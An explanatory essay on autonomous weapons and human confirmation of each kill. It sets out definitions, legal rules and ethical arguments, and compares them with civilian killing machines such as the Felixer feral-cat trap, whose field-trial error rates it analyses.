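# Autonomous weapons that kill living targets, and whether a human must confirm each kill

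## What an autonomous weapon is and what it means to confirm a kill

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. It searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no input from its crew during the engagement. The international lawyer Aurel Sari observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Advances in sensors and machine learning are now enabling weapons to recognise more kinds of targets by themselves, including people.

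The central dispute about these weapons is whether a person must approve each target before the weapon strikes it. States have discussed this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Much of the argument is confused because people mean different things by the same words. Two people may agree that a human must be in control, while one is thinking of an officer who switches a weapon on and the other of an officer who looks at a picture of a particular man and approves the strike.

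### An attack in six steps

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to find and destroy mobile rocket launchers behind the front. Before take-off, commanders and their lawyers determine that rocket launchers are lawful targets. Engineers build a target profile, the set of sensor readings (shape, heat, movement) that the drone's software will treat as indicating a launcher, and someone sets how close a match must be. A commander chooses the area and hours of the search, and an operator activates the drone.

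An attack from the air has six stages. A drone's camera picks up something long and warm beside a wood (detection). The software compares it with the target profile and finds a good match (identification). Two nearby vehicles match less well, so this one becomes the target (selection). An operator looks at the picture and agrees (approval), the drone dives (firing), and a second drone films what is left (assessment). Military doctrine divides much the same work slightly differently, into "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

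A person can act at every one of these steps. They might detect a target unaided by watching the video, recognize that a supposed launcher is a civilian van, choose a different vehicle, call off the dive, or decide afterwards that the wreck needs a second strike. A weapon must detect a target and fire at it to carry out an attack, but its software can omit approval and go straight from selecting the target to firing. Human confirmation means that a person approves one particular target before the weapon uses force against it.

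Taking people out of the other steps matters more at some steps than at others. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that software that follows a target a human has already identified is much less troubling than software that finds the target and then hands it to a human to follow. They therefore recommend describing autonomy function by function instead of calling a whole vehicle "autonomous".

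*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) examines two Israeli weapons that can attack without anyone approving the individual target. With both, people decide beforehand which categories of object are lawful targets, and the machine picks out the individual object. The Harpy is a drone that carries its own warhead and attacks radars. Its users decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of radar signatures and set how confident a match must be. They don't need to know where any radar is. The Harpy circles over the area, compares each emission with the library, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 can work from camera images in its automatic recognition mode. This leaves more to the software, because it has to use visible features as a proxy for whatever makes an object a military one in law.

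### The definitions and the "loop"

The usual starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The 2026 wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, describes weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention", as quoted by Sari.

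These two definitions are nearly equivalent, and neither requires artificial intelligence, learning or any other sophistication. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and contrast it with more demanding ones. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened its wording. The standard view is the better one to work with, because a definition so strict that it excludes existing machines is little help in judging them.

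The Department of Defense distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, without needing an operator to supervise it. The department also counts supervised autonomous weapons as autonomous, though their operators can step in and stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

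Most public discussion uses different terms, which treat a decision as a loop that may or may not include a human. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to weapons that act with no human supervision.

"In the loop" suggests that a person completes each shot, but an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks makes one decision, after which semi-autonomous weapons may strike ten times. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, the software may even set the order of the targets and the moment of firing. Writers also disagree about what the loop phrases mean. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) treats "on the loop" as another name for "semi-autonomous", and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has selected.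 Under the Congressional Research Service's scheme, that rifle is in the loop. *Warfare* also places the Phalanx out of the loop, on the ground that no human can monitor and react as fast as the gun does. But a Phalanx whose crew can halt it looks like a supervised weapon, which would put it on the loop.

Under the department's definition, a stop button makes a weapon like the Phalanx supervised only if someone can press it before unacceptable damage occurs. That depends on the speed of the attack and the attention of the crew, so a gun that meets the condition on a quiet day may not meet it during a salvo.

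A weapon may also be able to do more than its users let it do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. The CCW's group of government experts took a different view in the report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. Shortly before the adoption, he read out how the group understood its own definition and said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." On that reading, the Altius is an autonomous weapon even when an operator must approve every target, because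 it is able to attack without that approval.

### Activating, designating, confirming and vetoing

People in this debate often confuse four human acts. Activating a weapon means launching it or switching it on. The person who activates a Harpy knows the kind of target, the area and the length of the mission, but not which radar the weapon will strike. Designating a target means picking out a particular object, person or group and assigning the weapon to it, so the human makes the initial choice. When confirming a target, the operator looks at something the software has found and decides whether to approve it. A veto is the power to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead.

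If the operator falls asleep or the radio link breaks, a weapon that needs confirmation does not attack, but a weapon subject only to a veto does. The two look alike on a screen, since both give the operator a picture and a button.

Designation is closer to confirmation. An operator who designates a truck has approved that target, and a second approval adds little if the weapon strikes the truck a few seconds later. But if the flight takes twenty minutes, the truck may have unloaded its soldiers and picked up refugees. In that case, it is legally no longer the target the operator approved. Activation involves no approval of a particular target. An officer who launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will destroy, so it is inaccurate to say that he "decided" to destroy that one.

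### Four hard cases

The landmine is the simplest machine that kills a person without anyone confirming the kill. It explodes when enough weight presses on its plate. The soldier who arms it only activates it, and may be dead or demobilised by the time anyone steps on it. Lundgren and Wood note that a mine is an autonomous weapon by the wording of the standard definition. Its target profile is a weight. Sari observes that selection in the ordinary sense presupposes several candidates and a criterion for preferring some of them. A mine meets its candidates one at a time, so one might object that it selects nothing, but it does have a criterion, since it explodes under a man or a heavy enough child and not under a hare. The Department of Defense avoids the issue by excluding mines from its directive, but the exclusion gives no reason to think that mines differ in kind from other autonomous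 weapons.

Whether a heat-seeking missile counts as autonomous depends on how people use it. If the pilot locks the seeker onto an aircraft before firing, the pilot has designated the target. Some missiles lock on only after launch, and the seeker then homes on whatever it finds in its field of view, which engineers call the acquisition basket. The U.S. Department of Defense still classes these as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the basket when the seeker activates. The classification therefore depends on a probability and on the crew's training. If the crew fires the same missile into a stretch of sky where a hostile aircraft may turn up, the missile selects its own target, as a Harpy does.

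A drone that keeps its lock after an operator has chosen the target is also semi-autonomous under the directive. Terminal guidance, the software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, counts as help in reaching a target already selected. Such drones have become important in Ukraine because they keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, though the operator can then no longer veto the strike. The classification is sound as long as the drone hits what the operator chose, but it is weaker when the target changes during the flight. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a human selected or any tank they find. The chair of the CCW group distinguished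 a group of targets that the attackers themselves have determined from a class within which the weapon picks, but this does not help much once the tanks in the group have mixed with others of the same type.

Software that only lists targets is a decision-support system: it proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack to people. It applies no force, so Sari concludes that it is not a weapon in law. The directive does not cover it either. This distinction holds only while a person decides whether to act on the list. The December 2025 draft of the CCW text, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". If an army connects its list-making program to a battery of drones and removes the officer who used to read the list, the combination fits that description, even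 though the program and the drones are unchanged.

### What "lethal" adds

Diplomats usually speak of *lethal* autonomous weapons, but Lundgren and Wood argue that lethality depends mostly on how a thing is used. A person can kill with a household hammer, and soldiers can fire high explosives at empty equipment without killing anyone. Lundgren and Wood define an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes war dogs and soldiers, who also select and engage targets. They add qualifiers to this base definition as needed. For lethality, they propose "designed to be lethal" or "designed to be less lethal", since nobody can guarantee that a weapon will not kill.

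The CCW group's final definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair recorded that the group had considered and not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. Lundgren and Wood object that this far too broad definition would cover even a missile interceptor, because debris from the missile it shoots down may fall on a town and kill someone. They are right about the breadth, but if the definition depended on what a weapon was designed to do, a manufacturer could state whatever purpose kept its product outside the rules.

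The June 2026 opening definition that Sari quotes does not include the phrase about loss of life. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the draft definition. After the final session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that changes in the last hours had diluted it, according to Arab48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026). The group would drop the word "lethal" because, much as the two philosophers argue, it describes an effect and not a feature of the weapon.

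Lundgren and Wood's list also includes whether the designers meant the weapon to target people or objects, which is a more useful qualifier for the question of confirming kills. A torpedo that recognises the sound of a warship is lethal, since it may drown two hundred sailors, but its target profile describes a ship. A weapon whose target profile describes a human body has to tell a soldier from a farmer, which is a different and harder task.

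### The rules that any attack must meet

The law of war applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the protocol, but much of it also binds states as customary law.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and at military objects. It also prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. Even when a category of target is lawful, such as rocket launchers, an attacker still has to determine whether the object in the camera's view belongs to it.

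Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule gives no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so someone has to weigh them for the particular target and its surroundings. In the Lieber Institute post, Sari reports wide agreement that current software cannot make such judgments.

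The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and making sure that the target about to be struck is the one that was classified. An operator who confirms a target has the opportunity to complete all four tasks, but the confirmation does not prove that the operator did so.

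A person hors de combat is out of the fight, and nobody may attack him. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, this covers anyone who has been captured, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier can gain this protection in a second by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. His uniform, body heat and position stay the same, so a target profile made up of such readings will still match him.

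Lawyers disagree about when a human must make these judgments if the weapon picks its own target. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that any strike that follows will be lawful. It therefore wants tight limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. Sari replies that there is no particular object to verify at activation, so part of the checking has to come later. The weapon could hand the decision back to a human, do the checking itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk. The first option is human confirmation, which Sari calls "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. The post offers no measurements to support this claim.

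Neither position makes confirmation of each target a legal duty. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for the rest it would have a person exercise judgment when activating the weapon. Sari finds nothing in the rule on verification that requires a human to do the checking. Anyone who holds that a person must approve every kill has to either argue for a new rule or show that software cannot do the checking that existing rules require.

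## Machines that kill microbes, parasites, starfish and cats without asking

In hospitals, fish farms, coral reefs and deserts, machines already use software to check targets and decide whether to kill them, usually without a person approving each kill. These machines are civilian, so the law of war does not govern them. They are relevant to the debate about autonomous weapons because their makers and regulators had to decide when a person no longer needed to approve each kill, and because researchers have counted one machine's mistakes.

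### Ultraviolet lamps and a laser for lice

Some hospitals disinfect rooms with robots that carry ultraviolet lamps. The robot drives around an empty ward while its lamps emit short-wave light, which damages the genetic material of bacteria and viruses until they can no longer multiply. It treats every surface the light reaches without detecting individual microbes, so there is no target for a person to confirm. Because the light can burn skin and eyes, the robot has sensors that should switch the lamps off when someone walks in.

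Some fish farms use a laser that targets individual salmon lice, parasites a few millimetres long that feed on the skin of the fish. The Norwegian company Stingray sells a device that hangs in the pen, scans passing salmon with cameras, and fires a short pulse at each louse its software detects. The fish would swim on before a person could approve a pulse, and there is little reason to require approval, because a mistaken pulse should do the fish little harm. The design relies on the salmon's shiny scales reflecting light that the darker louse absorbs.

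### COTSbot

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat living coral, and outbreaks have damaged large parts of the Great Barrier Reef. Divers kill them one at a time by injection. In 2015 Queensland University of Technology presented COTSbot, an underwater robot that finds the starfish with a camera and injects them with a mechanical arm.

Its developers took people out of the decision in stages. At first, a person had to approve every injection. Later, the machine ran autonomously while people monitored it. When the software could not reliably determine whether an image showed a crown-of-thorns starfish, it sent the image to a person.

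The early approvals protected other sea life and, because a person agreed or disagreed with the software each time, showed the developers how often it was right before it could act on its own. Later, people saw only the cases where the software had low confidence. That saves a great deal of labour, but it works only if the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. If it identifies a harmless animal as a crown-of-thorns starfish with high confidence, nobody sees the image until after the injection.

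Holding back also does little harm when the target is a starfish. Starfish move slowly, so the robot can return for one later, and a starfish that escapes altogether only eats a little more coral.

### How the Felixer picks out a cat

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track and sprays poison on feral cats. Cats have contributed to most of Australia's 30 or so extinctions of native mammals since European settlement, and they are hard to poison with bait because they prefer live prey. The Felixer instead squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) onto the cat's flank from up to four metres away, and the cat swallows the gel while grooming.

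Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe how the device identifies a target. It has four laser rangefinders arranged in a diamond. To count as a target, a passing animal must break two of the beams at once, at about the same distance, and move at the speed of a cat or a fox. It must not break the top beam, or block the bottom one for longer than a walking cat's legs would. A camera photographs whatever crosses the beams, whether or not the device fires.

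This profile describes only a moving shape. Researchers test a newly installed Felixer by pushing a plastic cutout of a cat past it, and it fires.

The person who sets up a Felixer chooses the place, the period and how close a match the software must find, but not which cats it kills. The crew of a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, makes much the same choices. Newer Felixers add a camera with image-recognition software, but the software still selects the individual cats within limits set by a person.

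Nobody could confirm these kills in practice, because the cat would be gone by the time a ranger looked at a picture. Doing without confirmation also saves labour. Moseby, McGregor and Read estimated in *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* that installing 20 devices took 18 hours, which meant nearly two cats killed per hour of work. Trapping and shooting just outside the same reserve removed 0.09 cats per hour.

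### The six-week trial and what zero errors can prove

Moseby and her co-authors ran the trial behind that estimate in February and March 2018 at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in South Australia, and published it in 2020. They put the 20 Felixers in a 26-square-kilometre paddock where about 50 cats lived. They defined success as firing at more than 60% of passing cats and less than 5% of everything else that passed.

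The Felixers fired on 33 of the 43 occasions when a cat passed them (77%). On the other ten, the cat had crouched or walked past at an angle. The Felixers did not fire during any of the 1,024 passes by birds, marsupials, vehicles, people and other things. The researchers estimated that the cat population fell by nearly two-thirds, and a professional shooter killed the 19 cats that remained.

A device that makes no errors in 1,024 passes could still have an error rate of up to 0.29%, or about one wrong firing in 340 passes, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each pass independently has a chance *p* of a wrong firing, the chance of no errors in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

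Even this limit makes the machine look somewhat better than the evidence supports. The 1,024 passes include 201 by vehicles, which produce sensor readings nothing like a cat's, and 246 images that the researchers could not identify. Only 547 were passes by identified animals, and just one of those animals was a bilby, a threatened marsupial that conservationists particularly want to protect. The passes were also not independent, and we learn much less from repeated visits by one wagtail than from the same number of visits by different animals. Two of the 20 devices recorded 78% of the birds, mostly because the same few kinds kept standing in front of them.

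People made up 30 of the passes, and for them alone the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%. A Felixer probably ignores nearly all people who walk past, because its sensors look for something the height of a cat, but the trial itself doesn't establish that.

### More places, more mistakes

A longer trial did find errors. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports on up to nine devices used over 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert, in the far north-west of New South Wales. The devices recorded 17,425 passes. They fired on 292 of 1,144 passes by cats and on one of four by foxes, which are also targets. They fired wrongly 11 times, at eight red kangaroos, a euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby, and a tumbleweed rolling past in a dust storm. None of the 273 passes by people set them off.

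The kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours, so they broke both beams that a cat would break. The bilby passed a device on a less strict setting, at a spot where staff had dragged the ground smooth to look for cat tracks. Neither animal looks much like a cat to a person.

Pedler and colleagues correctly report 99.93% accuracy on non-targets, but most of the passes behind that figure were easy ones: over 5,500 by small rodents, 3,527 by windblown debris and other things that were clearly not animals, and 2,389 by vehicles. The share of shots that were wrong is more telling. The devices fired 304 times, and 11 of those shots, about one in 28, were wrong. A ranger shown a picture before every shot would have had to look at about ten a month, and could have stopped all 11 wrong ones.

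The operators could also miss fewer cats by accepting more mistaken firings at kangaroos. On the conservative setting, the Felixers fired at 20% to 23% of passing cats and 0.4% of passing kangaroos. On the standard setting, they fired at 40% to 43% of the cats and 2.3% of the kangaroos. The state's parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first two years. The newest model, which uses image recognition, fired at 44% of cats and at nothing else, but its trial was much shorter.

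Trials elsewhere suggest that the device's accuracy depends heavily on which animals live nearby. In the forests of south-western Australia, Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, found one misidentification in 4,296 detections on the conservative setting and 28 in 3,733 on the standard one. Rickards and her colleagues tested the device without poison in Tasmania, where the software marked Tasmanian devils, an endangered marsupial carnivore, as targets in 23.1% of 528 passes.

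| Trial | What passed the device | Passes | Wrongly marked as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moseby and colleagues, South Australia | Everything except cats | 1,024 | 0 |
| Pedler and colleagues, New South Wales | Kangaroos, conservative setting | 979 | 4 (0.4%) |
| Pedler and colleagues, New South Wales | Kangaroos, standard setting | 222 | 5 (2.3%) |
| Wayne and colleagues, Western Australia | All detections, conservative setting | 4,296 | 1 (0.02%) |
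| Wayne and colleagues, Western Australia | All detections, standard setting | 3,733 | 28 (0.75%) |
| Rickards and colleagues, mostly Tasmania | Tasmanian devils | 528 | 122 (23.1%) |
| Rickards and colleagues, mostly Tasmania | Wombats | 25 | 3 (12%) |

Rickards and colleagues had expected trouble with quolls, spotted carnivores about the size of a cat. The software marked one spotted-tailed quoll in 507 passes and no eastern quolls in 154. The photographs suggest that the quolls' shorter legs and bounding gait distinguished them from cats. A zoologist's idea of what looks like a cat therefore did not reliably predict what the sensors would mistake for one, and only a test with the local animals revealed the problem with devils.

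The Felixer's error rate depends on its software version, its settings and the animals around it. During the Strzelecki trial alone, the manufacturer upgraded the software 11 times. Even a test at the site where the device will be used can mislead. In the Western Australian forests, Felixers marked 52% to 69% of passing cats as targets while they were only taking photographs, but 31% to 42% once they held poison. Wayne and colleagues suspect that the rates differ because cats can pass a harmless device repeatedly, while poisoned cats do not come back.

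John Read, who co-wrote the South Australian, New South Wales and Tasmanian papers, works for Ecological Horizons, the company that developed the Felixer. This is a reason for some caution about the good results, although he also co-wrote the paper with the worst results.

### The conditions for a permit

Australian regulators have allowed the Felixer to kill without human confirmation, but they have set conditions on nearly every other part of its use. For the 2018 trial, the national pesticide regulator required the device to run for two weeks without poison first, a requirement that earlier photographic trials on the reserve had met. Western Australia's rules were stricter. According to the Western Australian Feral Cat Working Group's *Felixer grooming traps*, in July 2023 the state required four weeks of photographs at the site, and an official had to see the results before the user could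 buy any poison. The device had to be kept out of public sight under a double-locked hood and hold no more than ten cartridges.

In New South Wales, the *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022*, from the state's environmental regulator, the NSW EPA, sets the terms for using Felixer cartridges. Users must take a training course, and an official must assess the risk of each user and location. The landholder must consent in writing. Every landholder within a kilometre must get at least 72 hours' notice, including a warning to restrain dogs and other pets that might set the device off. Poison signs must stand at the entrances, and users must record where each device stands and remove the cartridges at the end. A breach can cost an individual up to A$60,000 and a corporation up to A$120,000.

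NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* (2020), which governed the earlier trial period, also prohibited use within 150 metres of a habitation and required users to report any non-target animal that the poison killed. The 2022 order does not repeat those two conditions, but it applies in addition to the requirements on the product's approved label.

Other permissions are similarly narrow. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that Victoria allows the device only on specified public land, after a senior land manager has obtained a permit. The Tasmanian environment department's *Group Permit for the management of invasive (non stock) species* (NRE Tas, 2025) lists Felixers among the methods for killing cats on Three Hummock Island and a neighbouring island. The NSW Government Gazette (2025) records a plan to use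 them in Yiraaldiya National Park to clear cats from an area before the parks service reintroduces native species.

### What made it acceptable not to ask

The low moral standing that people give the targets explains much of why these machines are allowed to kill without confirmation. Hardly anyone thinks a bacterium or a louse is owed an individual decision. Feral cats are a harder case because they can suffer, and collared cats in the Strzelecki trial took between one and a half and seven hours to stop moving after they were sprayed. Western Australia requires ethics advice for using a Felixer in research but no ethics approval for using it to control cats. But someone who thinks it is wrong to poison cats would still think so if a ranger approved each kill. Confirmation would mainly protect kangaroos, bilbies and pets, so whether it is needed doesn't depend only on the moral standing of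 cats.

The harm a mistake does matters more for that question, and designers can reduce it. With the Felixer, the harm depends on which animal is sprayed. Pedler and colleagues estimate that an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges, each holding 8 milligrams of poison, to reach the dose that kills half of such animals. For a bilby, the figure is one and a half cartridges, and since some animals die from less than that dose, a wrongly sprayed bilby may well be in danger. A young devil weighing just under two kilograms is in more danger still, because a single cartridge would reach that dose.

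Regulators also judged the machine against the methods it might replace, most of which don't involve a person looking at each animal. In one study in the same park as the Strzelecki trial, foxes and wild dogs ate none of the meat baits that staff had laid for them, while birds carried off 57.5%. A bait selects only for an appetite for meat, much as a landmine selects only for weight. A device that errs once in 28 shots is an improvement on baiting, but it may not be an improvement on a competent marksman. It isn't clearly cheaper than one either. Pedler and colleagues estimated A$274 to A$597 for each cat a Felixer fired at and A$299 to A$571 for each cat a professional shooter killed.

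Limiting where a weapon is used can partly make up for what its sensors cannot detect. Nothing in an animal's outline or gait shows whether it has an owner, so a Felixer would treat a lost pet as a feral cat. Its target profile is good enough in a remote or fenced reserve whose neighbours have kept their animals in, because nearly every cat there is feral. In a suburb, the same software would kill pets even when working correctly. Weapons that hunt for radars also depend on limits on place, since a radar in one area may be hostile and an identical one fifty kilometres away may guide airliners. Even for cats the limit is imperfect, because a poisoned cat can carry the toxin well away from the device. Researchers in the Strzelecki Desert found carcasses several hundred metres away and advised caution near houses.

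Someone also has to be accountable for what the machine does. The New South Wales rules tie each Felixer to a trained user, a consenting landholder and an official who has assessed the site, and they can check its photographs to see what it did. But the penalties are for breaking the conditions of use, so nobody breaches the order just because a properly placed Felixer sprays a bilby. This is tolerable when the worst likely outcome is a dead marsupial, but it would be much less so if the victim could be a person.

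### Animals in the law of war

The law of war has no separate category for animals. Additional Protocol I distinguishes between persons and objects, and lawyers generally treat animals as objects. A mule that carries ammunition can be a military objective, like a truck, while a farmer's cow is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. The protocol also lists livestock among the objects civilians need to survive, and it prohibits destroying those objects to deny people food.

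The protocol covers wild animals chiefly as part of the natural environment. It prohibits methods of warfare that are likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to that environment, and the death of one animal would never reach that threshold. The rule protecting those who are hors de combat applies to "a person", so a military dog that lies down gains no protection from attack.

Shooting a wild boar may not legally count as an attack, because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The law of war therefore hardly restricts a machine that kills only boars. Armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and that duty would cover a machine that might hit a civilian by mistake.

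### An armed sentry and a wild boar

An army might put an automatic gun on the fence of a remote depot to shoot the wild boars that keep breaking through. The gun must not shoot people. Wild boars have about the same standing as feral cats, and the site has a fence and signs. If only these things mattered, the gun would qualify to kill without human confirmation as easily as a Felixer does.

The boar gun fails on the harm a mistake could do, because a bullet that can kill a boar can also kill a person. A boar is low, warm and about as heavy as a man, so the foreseeable hard cases are a soldier crawling under the wire, a wounded man dragging himself along the ground, and a child on hands and knees. The Felixer's sensors misclassified kangaroos as cats only when the kangaroos moved on all fours, so a test in which staff walk past the gun would miss the people it is most likely to shoot.

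Testing could not easily make up for this. In the South Australian and Strzelecki trials together, people passed a Felixer 303 times and it never fired at them, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 1%. A gun with the same record could still shoot one person a day if a hundred people walked past it daily. To show with 95% confidence that the gun shoots fewer than one person in a million, the army would need three million passes without an error. At a hundred a day that would take 82 years, and a software update partway through would put the earlier results in doubt. Simulations could test more passes in less time, but only in situations the testers had thought of.

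The obvious remedy is to require human confirmation, as COTSbot's developers did at first. The gun sends a picture to a guard and shoots only if the guard agrees that it shows a boar. The delay does almost no harm, because a boar that escapes in the meantime will at worst have damaged a fence. When waiting does so little harm and a mistake could kill a person, there is no good case for leaving the guard out.

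If the army resets the gun to shoot human intruders and ignore boars, killing a boar becomes a minor error, and software that tells the two apart fairly well may be good enough for that part of the task. But delay becomes dangerous if the intruders are armed. And although the fence could ensure that nearly every cat inside was feral, it cannot ensure that everyone who comes through it is an enemy soldier who is still fighting. Some may be deserters, thieves or lost farmers, who have a claim not to be killed by mistake that boars do not have.

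## What changes when the target is a person

A soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target, and his enemies may shoot him without warning, even while he eats or sleeps. If a machine kills him, nobody has made a mistake, so a critic of autonomous weapons has to explain what was wrong with the killing. Pointing to bad software isn't enough, because engineers may improve it. Philosophers call an objection deontological if it would forbid an act even when the act led to the best result. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set a demanding test for such objections, which must hold even if the machine would win a just war with the fewest deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops.

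### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has worked on military robots, argues that machines may one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His argument is roughly this:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war because they are afraid, angry or too quick to see what they expect.
2. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it need not shoot first, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it.
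3. With good sensors and fast processing, a machine could therefore come to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
4. An army should use the means of fighting that kills the fewest civilians.
5. Once machines reach that level, armies should use them in place of soldiers.

Some evidence supports the first premise. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on soldiers and marines who served in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted to harming noncombatants unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. The figures on conduct are self-reported, so the true ones may well be worse.

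The third premise is a prediction, and it is least secure when the target is a single person in a street. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, lists what a machine would have to get right. It would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, tell a fighter from a man who carries a gun because local custom expects it, count the civilians nearby, and judge the attack's military value. Writing in 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer doing all this without human-level intelligence, though he accepted that machines might become more reliable than people at attacking ships, tanks or aircraft within a defined area. Software has since become much better at interpreting scenes, so it would be rash to rest the case on what computers cannot do.

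Sparrow disputes the fourth premise, arguing that the average soldier is the wrong standard. An officer who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that other units kill three. That is true, but a well-tested machine's errors need not be deliberate or negligent. The law of war already tolerates some accidental deaths when attackers have taken every feasible precaution. For accidents, Arkin's standard seems more reasonable, and it would also favour a weapon that can examine its target over an artillery barrage that can't.

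The better reply is that Arkin compares a machine acting alone only with a frightened soldier on the spot, when an army could also send the machine and have a distant operator confirm each target. That operator's life is not in danger either, so he also has no need to shoot first. He may still be angry or biased, and whether such operators catch mistakes is an empirical question. But Arkin's first two premises mostly support keeping soldiers out of danger, which an army can do while still letting them decide whether to fire. Arkin himself has suggested letting an operator monitor the machine's reasoning and intervene, which would give the operator a veto.

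### Two soldiers whom nobody may shoot

Two soldiers are in front of an autonomous weapon. One climbs out of a trench, drops his rifle and raises his hands. The other has a bullet in his thigh and is crawling towards some trees with his rifle slung across his back. Both still match the weapon's target profile, but the law protects the first man, and it protects the second if his wound has left him unable to defend himself.

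The man with raised hands is the easier case because he is trying to show that he is surrendering. Engineers might train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag. Sparrow also considers a "surrender beacon", a transmitter that soldiers would carry and switch on to surrender. A machine that can hold its fire, as Arkin describes, has an advantage here. An infantryman may fire because the surrender could be a trick, whereas an army can risk losing a machine by having it hold fire until the surrender is clear.

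The machine could also stop and ask a person whenever it was unsure. Sparrow objects that if we cannot trust a machine to make moral judgments, we cannot trust it to notice when its judgments are unreliable. This goes too far, since engineers could make a weapon stop and ask whenever someone raises their arms, without the weapon understanding surrender. But the objection holds for cases nobody anticipated, as it did for COTSbot, the starfish-killing robot.

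The crawling man may give no signal. Sparrow points out that a gravely wounded soldier cut off from his comrades may never have had a chance to surrender, and a robot could easily take him for a man lying in ambush. A beacon doesn't help if he is too weak to reach it. People often recognise this situation from context, such as a shell burst a minute earlier or a trail of blood. But the case is hard for people too, because a wounded man loses his legal protection if he tries to escape. An operator looking at a grainy picture could misjudge whether he is crawling back to his unit or merely out of the open.

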